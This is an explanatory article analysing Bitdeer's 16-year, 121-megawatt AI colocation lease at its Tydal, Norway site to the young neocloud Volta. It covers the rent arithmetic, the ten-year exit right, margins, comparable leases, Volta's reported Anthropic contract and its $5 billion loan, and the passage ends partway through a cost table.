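# Bitdeer's Tydal data center lease to Volta and its move from bitcoin mining into AI

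## The companies, the site and the agreement

On 4 August 2026 the bitcoin mining company Bitdeer Technologies Group announced a 16-year lease at its data center in Tydal, a municipality in central Norway. Its subsidiary Tydal Data Center AS is leasing the space to Volta Tydal AS, a subsidiary of Volta, which develops and finances computing sites for artificial intelligence (AI). The lease covers 121 megawatts of power for computers. Bitdeer (2026) puts the contracted revenue, meaning the payments scheduled over the full term if both sides meet their obligations, at about $4.7 billion, though the tenant may leave after ten years without paying a fee. The site was a bitcoin mine, and Bitdeer is converting it for AI. It aims to open the first half of the leased space by 31 December 2026 and the second half by 31 March 2027.

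### What a bitcoin miner does and what it owns

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Thousands of computers hold copies of one public record of payments, and businesses called bitcoin miners compete to add new entries to it. A miner combines a batch of recent payments with a trial number and runs them through a fixed mathematical function, whose result nobody can predict without running it. Each attempt is called a "hash". If the result falls below a target, the miner may add the batch to the record and collects newly issued bitcoin and the fees on the payments. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and tries again.

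Since trial and error is the only method, a miner's expected income depends on its share of all the tries worldwide. The bitcoin software resets the target about every two weeks so that one batch goes through roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are running. Adding machines therefore changes how new bitcoin is divided among miners but not how much is created. Miners with cheap electricity and efficient machines do best.

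In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Bitdeer (2026) reported 243,000 machines mining for its own account, with a combined speed of 73 exahashes (73 billion billion tries) a second. This self-mining brought in $168.4 million in the quarter. Electricity cost $84.7 million, about half of that revenue. Depreciation and share-based pay came to another $79.8 million, and after other costs the business made a small gross loss.

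An AI company cannot use the mining machines, because their chips can do little besides hashing. It wants the land, the connection to the high-voltage grid, the transformers that lower the voltage, and a large supply of electricity, which utilities are slow to provide. A developer who starts with an empty field has to obtain all of this first. Bitdeer is developing a 300-megawatt site from the ground up at Weathersfield, Ohio, and does not expect power there until the last quarter of 2028. Tydal already had power, and Bitdeer plans to open the first halls there nine months after hiring a builder. Both target dates were still in the future as of 6 December 2026.

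In Bitdeer's *BTDR Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, the chief strategy officer, Haris Basit, told investors that demand for AI computing exceeded supply and that the shortage would last well into 2027 and beyond. He described "time to power", the wait before a site can draw electricity, as a critical variable. Basit was speaking for a company with power to sell, but the Ohio timetable supports his point. Bitdeer can also mine bitcoin at a site until an AI data center there is ready, which Michael Potter, the chief financial officer, described as a key advantage when Bitdeer (2026) presented its second-quarter results on 10 August.

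### Colocation and AI cloud

A company with a powered site can sell to the AI industry in two ways. In colocation, it rents out space, power and cooling to a tenant that brings its own computers. In an AI cloud business, it owns or leases AI chips and sells computing time on them. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Nvidia is their main designer.

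The choice determines who pays for the chips and who bears the risk that they sit idle or lose value. Bitdeer runs a small AI cloud business, where conditions changed quickly in early 2026. Basit said in May that the share of its GPUs in use had risen from 41% in January to 94% in March, and that the hourly price of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, had risen by about 40% since late 2025. Both increases favored Bitdeer, but use and prices could as easily have fallen. A fall would have hurt an AI cloud provider immediately, but it would not have affected a colocation landlord whose tenant could still pay the rent.

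Bitdeer has been both landlord and tenant in colocation contracts. At Tydal, it is the landlord and is not responsible for buying the GPUs. In Johor Bahru, Malaysia, it has signed a ten-year lease as the tenant of a new data center, which it plans to fill with Nvidia systems for its own AI cloud customers.

Basit said in May that Bitdeer prefers colocation for its larger sites, where a single tenant can commit to a great deal of capacity, and AI cloud for its smaller ones. In January 2026, according to the site list in its fourth-quarter 2025 results, Bitdeer (2026) was converting Tydal from "crypto" to "AI", with no business model specified. By May, in its first-quarter results, Bitdeer (2026) had changed the entry to "Crypto to Colocation".

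### IT megawatts and gross megawatts

Data center companies measure capacity in megawatts because power, more than floor area, limits how many computers a building can hold. IT megawatts are the power available to the computers. Gross megawatts are the site's total power, including what is needed for cooling and electrical losses. At Tydal, Bitdeer is to deliver 121 IT megawatts and estimates that this will take 133 gross megawatts, leaving about 12 megawatts for everything other than computing.

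Dividing the larger figure by the smaller gives the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

133 ÷ 121 ≈ 1.1

A PUE of 1.0 would mean every watt entering the site reached a computer. Basit attributes Tydal's expected 1.1 to the cold climate and chilled water from a nearby lake. The 1.1 is a design figure, since no tenant's computers are running there yet.

Bitdeer switches between gross and IT megawatts in its announcements. In the spring it described Tydal as a 180-megawatt project, which is the gross figure for the whole campus. In August it leased out 121 megawatts, which is the IT figure and the basis for the rent. The four halls that Volta is renting account for 133 of the gross megawatts, in two phases of 66.5 each. The other 47 belong to two further data halls, outside the Volta lease, that Bitdeer is developing for the second half of 2027.

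### Bitdeer and the Tydal site

Bitdeer is based in Singapore and listed on Nasdaq. It began as part of Bitmain, the Chinese maker of bitcoin mining machines that Jihan Wu co-founded, and became a separate company in 2021 under Wu, who is still its chairman and chief executive. The company mines bitcoin, hosts other people's mining machines, and designs its own machines under the name SEALMINER. In its summary of an April 2025 company filing, edgar.tools' *Bitdeer Technologies Group* lists an AI cloud service among the businesses still in development, but not colocation for AI tenants. Thirteen months later, Basit was presenting AI colocation to investors as one of four strategic businesses.

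Bitdeer says that it has about 3 gigawatts (3,000 megawatts) of electrical capacity worldwide. Added up by country, its site list for 31 July 2026 comes to this:

| Country | "Online" (MW) | "Pipeline" (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 836 | 1,096 |
| Bhutan | 600 | – |
| Norway | 264 | – |
| Ethiopia | 50 | – |
| Malaysia | 2 | 31 |
| Canada | – | 101 |
| Total | 1,752 | 1,228 |

"Online" capacity is the electricity supply available, whether or not computers are using it. Bitdeer includes all 180 megawatts at Tydal, which is still being converted, and 13 megawatts at Wenatchee in Washington State, where it has already removed the mining data center. The pipeline is less certain, because nearly half of it is a single site at Clarington, Ohio, where a lawsuit by a neighboring company may delay both power and construction. The 133 megawatts that serve the Volta lease are a little over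 4% of the full 3 gigawatts.

Bitdeer has been in Norway since 2018 and has two sites there. It still mines bitcoin at the smaller one, in Molde on the west coast. Tydal is in Trøndelag county, 25 kilometers from the Swedish border according to Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026). The data center is on the Kirkvollen industrial estate. Two Norwegian entrepreneurs, Lars Naas and Haakon Bryhni, founded the local company, Tydal Data Center AS, and Bryhni chairs it. Bitdeer's affiliates own the whole campus and retain ownership under the lease.

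Much of the site is nearly new. In autumn 2025, TipRanks' *Bitdeer mines 511 bitcoins in October* reported that Bitdeer had completed and fully switched on a 175-megawatt expansion for water-cooled mining machines at Tydal. Planning for the AI conversion was already under way. In May 2026, Basit told investors that workers were removing the mining machines, so part of the expansion was used for mining for well under a year.

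### Who supplies what

Four groups of companies stand between the Norwegian power grid and the people who will use the computing:

- Bitdeer, through Tydal Data Center AS, supplies the building, the power connection and the cooling.
- Volta rents the halls and sells a computing service from them.
- Dell Technologies is the technology provider, and the computers will run on Nvidia GPUs.
- An AI laboratory buys the computing from Volta.

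In August, Bitdeer described the laboratory only as "a leading AI lab". Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026), a Norwegian report published the same day, describes it as an American lab that will sell AI services to Europe. Bloomberg has since identified it as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to TheEnergyMag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*.

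The lease Bitdeer announced is with Volta's subsidiary, and Volta owes the rent. The laboratory's money reaches Bitdeer only through Volta, which is why Bitdeer wants banks to back Volta's payments. Basit said in August that when choosing Volta, Bitdeer had considered its technical ability to install GPUs on a large scale, the quality of the credit support it could bring, and whether it could move fast enough to keep up with construction.

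### From building contract to lease, March to August 2026

Bitdeer hired the builder before it had a tenant. On 30 March 2026 Bitdeer (2026) announced that Tydal Data Center AS had engaged Data Center Installations AS, a specialized Norwegian contractor, to convert the site, with completion expected as early as December. By May it had also ordered most of the equipment with long delivery times. This saved months but committed money to a building that nobody had yet agreed to rent. To limit the risk, Bitdeer followed the standard layouts recommended by the chip designer Nvidia, known as reference designs, because it expected most tenants to want something close to them. When an analyst asked in May how far the design could go without a customer, Basit answered that it was almost entirely settled and that talks with the most likely tenant were only about fine details.

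Basit also said then that signing a lease at Tydal was management's highest priority, and that the tenant would have either an investment-grade credit rating or a very good "credit wrapper", meaning a guarantee from a party with stronger credit.

Bitdeer's subsidiary signed a colocation lease for the site on 29 June, but the lease was not yet in effect (Bitdeer, 2026). It depended on conditions beyond Bitdeer's control, and the company gave no assurance that they would be met. TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site* pointed out that Bitdeer did not disclose the customer, the capacity, the length of the lease or its price. Bitdeer promised to provide these details once the lease took effect, which it expected within a month.

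Five weeks later, on 4 August, Bitdeer published the terms and named Volta. The same day, the Norwegian site Digi.no, citing the company, put the contract at 55 billion kroner, or nearly 76 billion with an optional eight-year extension. The 55 billion figure does not match Bitdeer's dollar amounts. Bitdeer puts the extended contract at about $8.0 billion, which implies a rate of 9.5 kroner to the dollar. At that rate, the $4.7 billion for the first 16 years is about 45 billion kroner, the figure Evertiq gave in October.

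In June, Bitdeer had described only one group of conditions, which required Volta to first complete "certain external customer and supplier arrangements". Bitdeer did not specify them. The companies it mentioned in August suggest that the customer was a laboratory buying the computing and the supplier was Dell, which would provide the machines. Volta would have had little reason to commit to 16 years of rent without both. Bitdeer presented these conditions only as examples, so there may have been others.

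Bitdeer's August announcement did not state that Volta had met the June conditions. It called the lease "executed", but Bitdeer had used the same word in June, when the lease was not yet in force. Stronger evidence is that Bitdeer had tied publication of the terms to the lease taking effect, and then published them. On 10 August Potter counted the agreement as long-term contracted revenue. Three months later, the lease had the same length, capacity and value in the third-quarter highlights reported by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026). It is therefore reasonable to treat the lease as in effect since August. At that point, however, the bank guarantees for Volta's rent were still only "anticipated", and Bitdeer could terminate the lease if Volta missed certain milestones in arranging them.

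## How the rent is calculated and how much of it is certain

Volta's rent depends on how much power Bitdeer reserves for Volta's computers, not on floor area or how much computing Volta sells. The headline total of $4.7 billion is based on a monthly rate per kilowatt, the 121 IT megawatts, and a fixed yearly increase of 3%, known as an escalator. But Volta can leave after ten years, and the rent for those years totals only about $2.7 billion.

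### Rebuilding the headline figures

In its August announcement, Bitdeer gave an average rate of about $202 per kilowatt per month over 16 years, but no rate for the first year. Working backward from the average and the escalator gives a starting rate of about $160. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, so the rent for the first full year is:

$160 × 121,000 kilowatts × 12 months ≈ $232 million

In the second year Volta pays 3% more, about $239 million. Each later increase applies to a rent that has already gone up, so the total over n years is:

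$232 million × (1.03^n − 1) ÷ 0.03

Over 16 years, Volta would pay slightly more than 20 times the first year's rent. The same formula gives the totals for the other two periods that matter in this lease:

| Length of stay | Monthly rate in the final year (per kW) | Rent in the final year | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $209 | $303 million | $2.66 billion |
| 16 years | $249 | $362 million | $4.68 billion |
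| 24 years, with the renewal | $316 | $459 million | $8.0 billion |

The last two totals match the $4.7 billion and $8.0 billion that Bitdeer announced. The match at 24 years suggests that the rent would keep rising by 3% a year during the renewal instead of moving to the market rate.

The average rent of $202 per kilowatt per month comes from dividing $4.68 billion by 16 years, 12 months and 121,000 kilowatts. Bitdeer's other headline rate, $2.4 million a year per IT megawatt, is the same average in different units. Both overstate the rent in the early years. Volta would pay about $1.9 million per IT megawatt in the first year, and the monthly rate would not pass $202 per kilowatt until the ninth.

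The calculation treats all 121 megawatts as starting on the same day, but Bitdeer plans to deliver the second half three months after the first. Three months' rent on half the capacity is about $29 million, less than 1% of the 16-year total. Bitdeer would lose that money if the whole lease ends on one date, but would receive it later if each phase has its own 16-year term. The announcement does not specify which applies. If either phase is late, each month of delay holds back about $9.7 million of rent.

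The 55 billion kroner that Digi.no first reported for the 16 years is most likely a mistake, because it does not fit the outlet's own figure of nearly 76 billion for 24 years. If both were right, the last eight years would bring in about 21 billion, or 2.6 billion a year. That is less than the average of 3.4 billion a year for the first 16, even though the rent rises every year. Eight days later, Digi.no used 45 billion in *Tydal gir en million GPU-timer til NTNU og Simula* (Fossen, 2026), an article about a gift of computing time from the data center.

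### The right to leave after ten years

Volta may end the lease at the ten-year point without paying a fee. If the first phase opens on time, that will be around the end of 2036. The remaining six years are 38% of the term but account for about $2.0 billion of the $4.7 billion, or 43%, because the rent is highest at the end.

Bitdeer disclosed the termination right in its announcement, but only in the detailed list of terms, below the highlights and the opening paragraphs where the $4.7 billion appears. Sandmark's *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue, Lost Money on Every Line* (2026) wrongly states that the announcement omits it.

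The right matters most if data center rents fall. In the eleventh year Volta would owe about $215 per kilowatt per month. If similar space elsewhere then cost $150, Volta could move out or use the threat of moving to negotiate a lower rent. If similar space cost $300, Volta would stay and keep paying $215. Bitdeer therefore bears much of the loss in a weak market but gets no more than its 3% annual increase in a strong one.

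Moving a data center is expensive, which gives Bitdeer some protection against Volta leaving. A tenant has to find another site with enough power, and its service may stop during the move. But moving will cost less than usual around 2036. Bitdeer is building the halls for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of computers, and any that Volta installs at the start will be ten years old by then. Volta would probably have to buy new machines whether it stayed or left, and could have them delivered to a different building.

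On Bitdeer's August results call, Basit said Volta could terminate the lease "at the end of year 10", which suggests it has only one chance to leave. If so, staying past that date would commit Volta to the remaining six years. A right that continued after year ten would be worth more to Volta, because it could wait for rents to fall before deciding.

The eight-year renewal is also Volta's choice. It would add about $3.3 billion, starting at roughly $257 per kilowatt per month. Volta has little reason to accept that rate unless other space costs at least as much. A third of the $8.0 billion comes from the first ten years, and the rest depends on Volta deciding to stay at year ten and again at year 16.

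Bitdeer plans to borrow against the lease, so Sandmark asked it about the termination right. Bitdeer replied that it did not expect any meaningful effect on its debt plans, but it did not say whether lenders would lend less against a 16-year lease that can be terminated at year ten. That probably depends on the length of the loan. A lender who expects full repayment within ten years can ignore the later rent, but one relying on a refinancing or sale at year ten has to consider whether the building will still have a tenant.

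### What the later rent is worth today

Investors value a dollar of rent paid in 2042 less than one paid in 2027, because they could invest the earlier dollar and because more can go wrong before the later one arrives. Adding up 16 years of rent ignores this difference, so investors discount future payments. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now.

The table applies that rate to the Tydal rent, assuming each year's rent arrives at the end of the year. The 10% is an illustration, not a rate that Bitdeer or its lenders have announced.

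| Period | Scheduled rent | Value at the start of the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | $2.66 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Years 11–16 | $2.02 billion | $0.56 billion |
| All 16 years | $4.68 billion | $2.2 billion |

Discounting cuts the headline figure by more than half. It also makes the termination right look less damaging, since the first ten years provide 57% of the scheduled dollars but 74% of the discounted value. The renewal adds $3.3 billion to the headline figure but less than $0.5 billion to the discounted value. These values are for rent alone, before the costs of running the site, and assume that Volta pays every bill.

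The escalator is fixed at 3%, so the later rent will lose purchasing power if inflation averages more than that and gain if it averages less. Bitdeer also quotes the rent in dollars but has to pay local staff and suppliers in Norway, so a stronger krone would raise those costs in dollar terms. Bitdeer lists exchange rates among the risks to the project.

### Who pays for electricity, and who keeps the site running

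Commercial leases differ in how they divide a building's running costs. In a gross lease, the tenant pays one sum and the landlord covers the costs from it. In a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. In a modified gross lease, the landlord and tenant agree how to split these costs.

The Tydal lease is a modified gross lease. Volta pays a base rent and a service fee. Both rise by 3% a year, and the $202 average includes both. Volta also reimburses Bitdeer for all its electricity, an arrangement called a pass-through. The $4.7 billion includes only the base rent and service fees, not these reimbursements.

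If the four halls drew their full 133 gross megawatts all year, they would use about 1.17 million megawatt-hours. Sandmark reports that Bitdeer paid an average of $44 per megawatt-hour for electricity in the second quarter. Tydal's price may differ, but at $44 the yearly bill would be about $51 million, more than a fifth of the first year's rent. Because electricity costs are passed through to Volta, it would have to pay the extra $51 million if the price doubled.

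Basit told investors that this protects Bitdeer's margin from swings in energy prices. Sandmark went further, arguing that the lease removes the exposure to both bitcoin and power prices that Bitdeer has in mining. The lease does remove the direct exposure at these four halls, but some indirect exposure remains, because expensive power at Tydal would make Volta's computing less profitable and give Volta another reason to leave at year ten. Bitdeer may also have to pay the electricity supplier before Volta reimburses it. At $44 per megawatt-hour, one month without reimbursement from Volta would leave Bitdeer about $4 million short, in addition to any missing rent.

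The cooling system affects the electricity bill as well. The estimate of 133 gross megawatts assumes a PUE of 1.1. At 1.2, the same computers would need about 145 megawatts. Volta would presumably pay for the extra electricity, unless the lease caps the PUE that Bitdeer can bill for. The campus has only 180 megawatts, so the extra 12 megawatts would have to come from the 47 that Bitdeer is keeping for its own projects.

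Bitdeer still has to run the building. Basit said each phase would be completely ready for the customer's GPUs on its target date, so Bitdeer is responsible for finishing the power and cooling systems and testing them together. The contract is a lease and services agreement, and Volta's service fee pays for work that continues after the opening. The pass-through covers electricity but not repairs, so it does not help Bitdeer if a transformer fails or a pump stops.

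Data center contracts usually set a minimum for uptime, the share of time that power and cooling are available. A landlord that misses it gives the tenant a credit against the rent, and repeated failures may allow the tenant to leave early. Bitdeer's announcement contains no uptime guarantee, scale of credits or penalty for late delivery, so readers cannot estimate how much rent a serious failure would put at risk. For scale, all four halls together earn about $640,000 of rent a day in the first year.

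Haakon Bryhni, who chairs the local company, says the site has two grid connections, and Basit described its grid connection as among the most reliable in Europe. Having two reduces the risk that a single fault outside the site will cut off the tenant, but doesn't protect against faults inside the building, where Bitdeer's equipment is new and has not yet supported an AI tenant.

### From a 90% margin to profit

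Bitdeer estimates a net operating income (NOI) margin of about 90% on the lease, a measure that property companies use for individual buildings. To calculate it, Bitdeer subtracts the property's direct operating expenses, property taxes and insurance from the expected colocation revenue, then divides the result by that revenue. The share of rent that Bitdeer will keep as profit is much lower.

In an average year of the 16-year term, the calculation looks like this:

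| | Average year |
|---|---|
| Rent and service fees | $293 million |
| Direct operating expenses, property taxes and insurance | about −$29 million |
| Net operating income | about $263 million |

In the first year, when the rent is lowest, a 90% margin would leave about $23 million for running costs. Digi.no reported that the local company had around 50 employees in August. Even at $150,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million, leaving about $15 million for maintenance, insurance, property taxes and other costs. The margin estimate is plausible, at least for a site where the tenant pays for electricity, but Bitdeer has not yet run these halls for an AI tenant, so it has no actual costs to compare with the estimate.

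Rising costs would not change the margin much. If running costs started at $23 million and grew by 5% a year while the rent grew by 3%, costs would reach about $48 million in the sixteenth year and the margin would be 87%. An empty hall or a long outage would do far more damage, because Bitdeer would lose rent while most of its costs continued.

How Bitdeer accounts for electricity can also change the margin without changing the profit. Suppose Bitdeer pays a $51 million power bill and Volta reimburses it in full. If Bitdeer leaves out both payments, first-year NOI is $209 million on revenue of $232 million, a margin of 90%. If it counts the reimbursement as revenue and the bill as a cost, NOI is still $209 million, but revenue is $283 million and the margin falls to 74%. Bitdeer's estimate appears to use the first method, so a lower margin in its future accounts would not necessarily mean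 the site had done worse than planned.

Several large costs come after NOI:

- **Overheads:** These include head-office staff, sales and professional fees. Sandmark reports that general and administrative costs for the whole company were $34 million in the second quarter.
- **Share-based pay:** Bitdeer pays some of its staff partly in shares, which is a cost to existing shareholders even though no cash leaves the company.
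- **Depreciation:** Accountants spread the cost of the building and its equipment over the years of use. The roughly $500 million that Bitdeer still had to spend in August would add about $31 million a year if spread evenly over 16 years, or $50 million over ten.
- **Interest:** Bitdeer intends to borrow against the project, and lenders will receive their payments before shareholders receive anything.
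- **Tax:** Bitdeer's definition of NOI subtracts property taxes but not tax on profits.

These later costs can be large. In the second quarter, depreciation and share-based pay used up nearly all of Bitdeer's self-mining revenue left after electricity. Bitdeer told Sandmark that its underlying cash margins were healthy but gave no figure. Tydal's buildings should last longer than mining machines, so depreciation should take a smaller share of the revenue there.

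The revenue in Bitdeer's accounts may also differ from the cash it receives. Bitdeer adopted US accounting standards in January 2026, and under those rules a landlord with an ordinary operating lease generally spreads fixed rent evenly over the term. Bitdeer would then report more than the $232 million Volta pays in the first year and less than Volta pays in the last. It would report about $293 million a year if the rent were spread over 16 years, or about $266 million if the accountants counted only the ten years before Volta can leave. Bitdeer warns that its contract totals are scheduled payments, not revenue under these standards.

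### How the rate compares with other miners' leases

Other bitcoin miners have signed leases with AI companies and announced totals in the billions. These totals are hard to compare because the leases differ in size and length. A monthly rate per IT kilowatt is easier to compare, but the escalator still raises the average on a longer lease, so a fair comparison averages the Tydal rent over the same number of years as the other lease.

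Two American leases from late 2025 are points of comparison. In September, Cipher Mining announced a ten-year agreement with Fluidstack, a company that sells AI computing, for 168 IT megawatts in Texas. In December, Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease to Fluidstack for 245 IT megawatts in Louisiana, also with a 3% escalator.

| Lease | IT MW | Term | Announced value | Average monthly rate per IT kW | Tydal over the same term |
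|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher–Fluidstack | 168 | 10 years | $3.0 billion | $149 | $183 |
| Hut 8–Fluidstack | 245 | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $159 | $198 |

Tydal's rate is about a quarter higher in both cases, but the gap with Hut 8 is partly due to property costs. Tydal's rent has to cover these, while Hut 8's tenant pays most of them separately under a triple-net lease. Subtracting Bitdeer's estimated 10% for those costs lowers the Tydal rate from $198 to about $179, around 13% above Hut 8's.

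Mixing up gross and IT megawatts would distort the comparison even more. Cipher's agreement provides for up to 244 gross megawatts to support the 168 for computers. Dividing its $3 billion by the gross figure gives $102 per kilowatt per month, which would make Tydal look almost 80% more expensive than Cipher's site.

The rent also doesn't show whether a landlord's shareholders gave up part of the company to obtain the tenant. Google guaranteed part of Fluidstack's obligations to Cipher and received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for about 5% of Cipher. Bitdeer issued no shares or warrants as part of the Tydal transaction.

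Bitdeer therefore seems to have obtained a good price by the standards of late 2025. Timing probably explains some of it, since Bitdeer signed eight to eleven months after these announcements, and by May Basit was describing a shortage of AI computing. Some of the extra rent may also compensate Bitdeer for the risk of leasing to a new company that can leave after ten years. TheEnergyMag reports that Volta was founded only in 2026.

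## Who pays Volta and what guarantees its rent

Volta was about six months old when it committed to at least ten years of rent at Tydal, totaling roughly $2.7 billion. It plans to pay with revenue from a six-year, $10 billion computing contract, reportedly with Anthropic. If Volta stops paying, Bitdeer expects to collect from banks through about $1.3 billion of letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay a creditor up to a set sum if stated conditions are met. In October, Volta borrowed $5 billion to buy chips and back the letters, at one of the highest interest rates in the AI industry. It is unclear from public information whether the banks have issued the letters.

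### A tenant founded in January 2026

Ricard Boada set up Volta in January 2026 with £1 of share capital, according to company filings cited in *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026). Boada, who was 33 in August, had just left Brookfield Asset Management's infrastructure business, where he worked on AI deals. His co-founder, Sofia Gumuzio, also came from Brookfield. By August, Volta said it had about 100 staff in London, Palo Alto and New York. It may not file its first accounts until the end of September 2027, nine months after the target date for Tydal's first phase.

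Volta is a neocloud, one of the young companies that rent out access to AI chips. Boada argues that investors should finance computing "with the principles and scale of infrastructure". In practice, Volta signs a customer for several years and then borrows heavily against the expected payments.

Volta also has money from shareholders. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises a16z on Volta’s US$300 Million Series A* (2026) confirms a $300 million round led by the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Altimeter. Nvidia, Dell and a firm called Matter also took part. Young traces the Dell money to the family office of Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Technologies. Stanciuc's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation* (2026) reported that the round valued Volta at $2.4 billion.

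Volta's valuation is weak evidence that it can pay rent, because it is the price investors put on the whole company when they bought part of it, not money Volta holds. The $300 million is cash, but it would cover less than 16 months of rent at the first-year rate. If Volta fails, shareholders such as Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz would lose their investment but would not owe Bitdeer the remaining rent. Bitdeer mentioned no parent-company guarantee of the Norwegian subsidiary's rent in its August announcement.

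Volta has other uses for its money. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* reports that Volta claims to have secured 1 gigawatt of power for data centers in the near term. That is more than seven times the gross power of its halls at Tydal. When Young asked about the status of its projects, Volta declined to answer but described a "broader near-term development pipeline" in North America and Europe.

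Volta would be hard to replace quickly, because Bitdeer is fitting out four halls for it alone and would have to find another company able to fill 121 megawatts with computers. Bitdeer would still have to pay its own lenders and staff while it looked. Volta also lacks the years of accounts and the credit rating that an older tenant could offer as reassurance, so Bitdeer needs a promise from somebody with more money.

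### Anthropic's six-year contract

Volta (2026) announced a $10 billion partnership with an unnamed AI lab when it launched publicly on 4 August. Bloomberg reported the same day that the lab was Anthropic and that the contract was for six years. It cited people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the deal was not public, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*.

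WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) noted that neither company had confirmed this by the following day. In mid-October, The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (2026) still cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources for the agreement. Many outlets have named Anthropic, but they repeat Bloomberg's reporting without independent evidence. The identification is probably right but remains unconfirmed.

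It is also unclear whether all $10 billion relates to Tydal. TheEnergyMag wrote in August that the companies had not disclosed the site's share. But Volta's own description links the two closely. According to WowTale's account of the launch, the $10 billion partnership is to develop one 133-megawatt "AI factory" in Europe with Bitdeer, which matches the gross power of the four halls in the lease.

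Anthropic looks able to pay. The contract costs it about $1.67 billion a year if spread evenly. TheEnergyMag put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $30 billion in April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic also has far larger commitments elsewhere, including more than $100 billion over ten years for Amazon's cloud technology, with up to five gigawatts of capacity. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists Google, Broadcom, AMD and CoreWeave among its suppliers.

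Tydal's 121 megawatts are a small addition to Anthropic's five gigawatts from Amazon, so Anthropic can easily afford the contract but could also do without the site when the contract ends.

Bitdeer's contract is only with Volta, so it could not bill Anthropic for unpaid rent if Volta lost Anthropic's payments on another project. Anthropic's computing contract with Volta is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic must pay for capacity it doesn't use, or whether it may cancel if the data halls open late.

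### The $5 billion loan

Volta needs most of its computers before it can sell any computing, so it has to borrow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that JPMorgan began approaching lenders about a $5 billion debt package in late August. By October, Goldman Sachs was selling the debt alongside JPMorgan.

The package consists of $3.7 billion for about 36,000 Nvidia GPUs and $1.3 billion for the lease. The Business Times reports that Volta will use the $1.3 billion to make lease payments to Bitdeer. But the Chinese journalist 李, citing the loan data service PitchBook LCD, describes it as cash collateral for letters of credit that support the lease (*不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*).

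If Volta spent the loan on rent, the money would run out early in the sixth year. Volta could instead leave it in place as collateral and pay the rent from its income. The collateral explanation is more convincing because the loan is the same size as the letters Bitdeer announced in August.

According to 李, the banks underwrote only the $1.3 billion, promising to lend any of it that investors did not take. They offered the $3.7 billion on a "best efforts" basis, with no such promise. The money for Bitdeer's security was therefore more certain than the money for the chips. Volta needed both, since letters of credit alone would not give it computers to rent out.

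Investors demanded better terms before lending. The banks had first proposed interest of 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate, and a price of 97 to 98 cents for each dollar of debt. On 15 October they sold the loan at 6.5 points and 95 cents, The Business Times reports. At that price Volta receives about $4.75 billion but owes $5 billion. It also has to pay a penalty if it repays early, which makes it harder to switch to a cheaper loan.

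The yields that the banks first advertised, 11.21% to 11.75%, imply a benchmark rate of about 4.5%. At that rate, Volta pays interest of around 11%, or roughly $550 million a year, before it repays any of the debt. The interest alone is more than twice the first year's rent at Tydal. An investor who bought the loan at 95 cents on the dollar and held it to maturity would earn a return of about 12%.

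Other companies have borrowed against GPUs for much less:

| Borrower | Amount | Interest above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points on the floating-rate part |
| Lambda | $926 million | 3 points |
| CoreWeave, July 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.5 points |
| Volta, October 2026 | $5 billion | 6.5 points |

CoreWeave's March loan had an investment-grade credit rating, as 李 notes. Lambda's loan did too, and it is backed by a contract with an investment-grade customer, according to BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*. Lambda must repay the loan in full by the end of 2030, on a schedule that follows the customer's payments.

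Volta's loan had no credit rating, which made it harder for collateralized loan obligations to hold. These funds pool many corporate loans and are the biggest buyers of this kind of debt. Their managers also disliked such a large sale by a first-time borrower in a nervous market, The Business Times reports. That week the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw "lenders’ skittishness" in the loan's high interest rate and in a provision that changes the rate if Volta obtains certain credit ratings.

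Lenders have sometimes wanted additional backing even when a deal was directly connected to Anthropic. When Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion for chips that Anthropic will use, the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover missed interest payments on the two senior parts of the debt, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The accounts of Volta's loan mention no comparable backer.

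Before the sale, 李 had suggested that a higher interest margin or a smaller loan would be a sign that investors had limited appetite for this risk. Volta raised the full amount but had to accept a lower price, so investors were willing to take the risk if they could earn about 12%.

Volta has also announced a $5 billion program with Azora, a Spanish investment firm, to finance the data centers it develops. In August, Stanciuc noted that nobody had said whether this program and JPMorgan's package were the same financing. The October buyers were ordinary loan investors, which suggests that the two are separate. But Azora's money may be for other sites, so it should not count as further support for the Tydal rent.

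### What the $10 billion has to cover

Rent is a modest part of Volta's costs. The table below assumes that all of Anthropic's $10 billion relates to Tydal, that Volta pays 11% interest, and that it repays the chip loan in six equal yearly installments. It also assumes that the $1.3 billion loan stays outstanding throughout, because the banks would be holding the cash. It prices electricity at the $44 per megawatt-hour that Bitdeer paid across its sites in the second quarter.

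| Over six years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments from Anthropic | $10.0 billion |
| Rent and service fees | −$1.5 billion |
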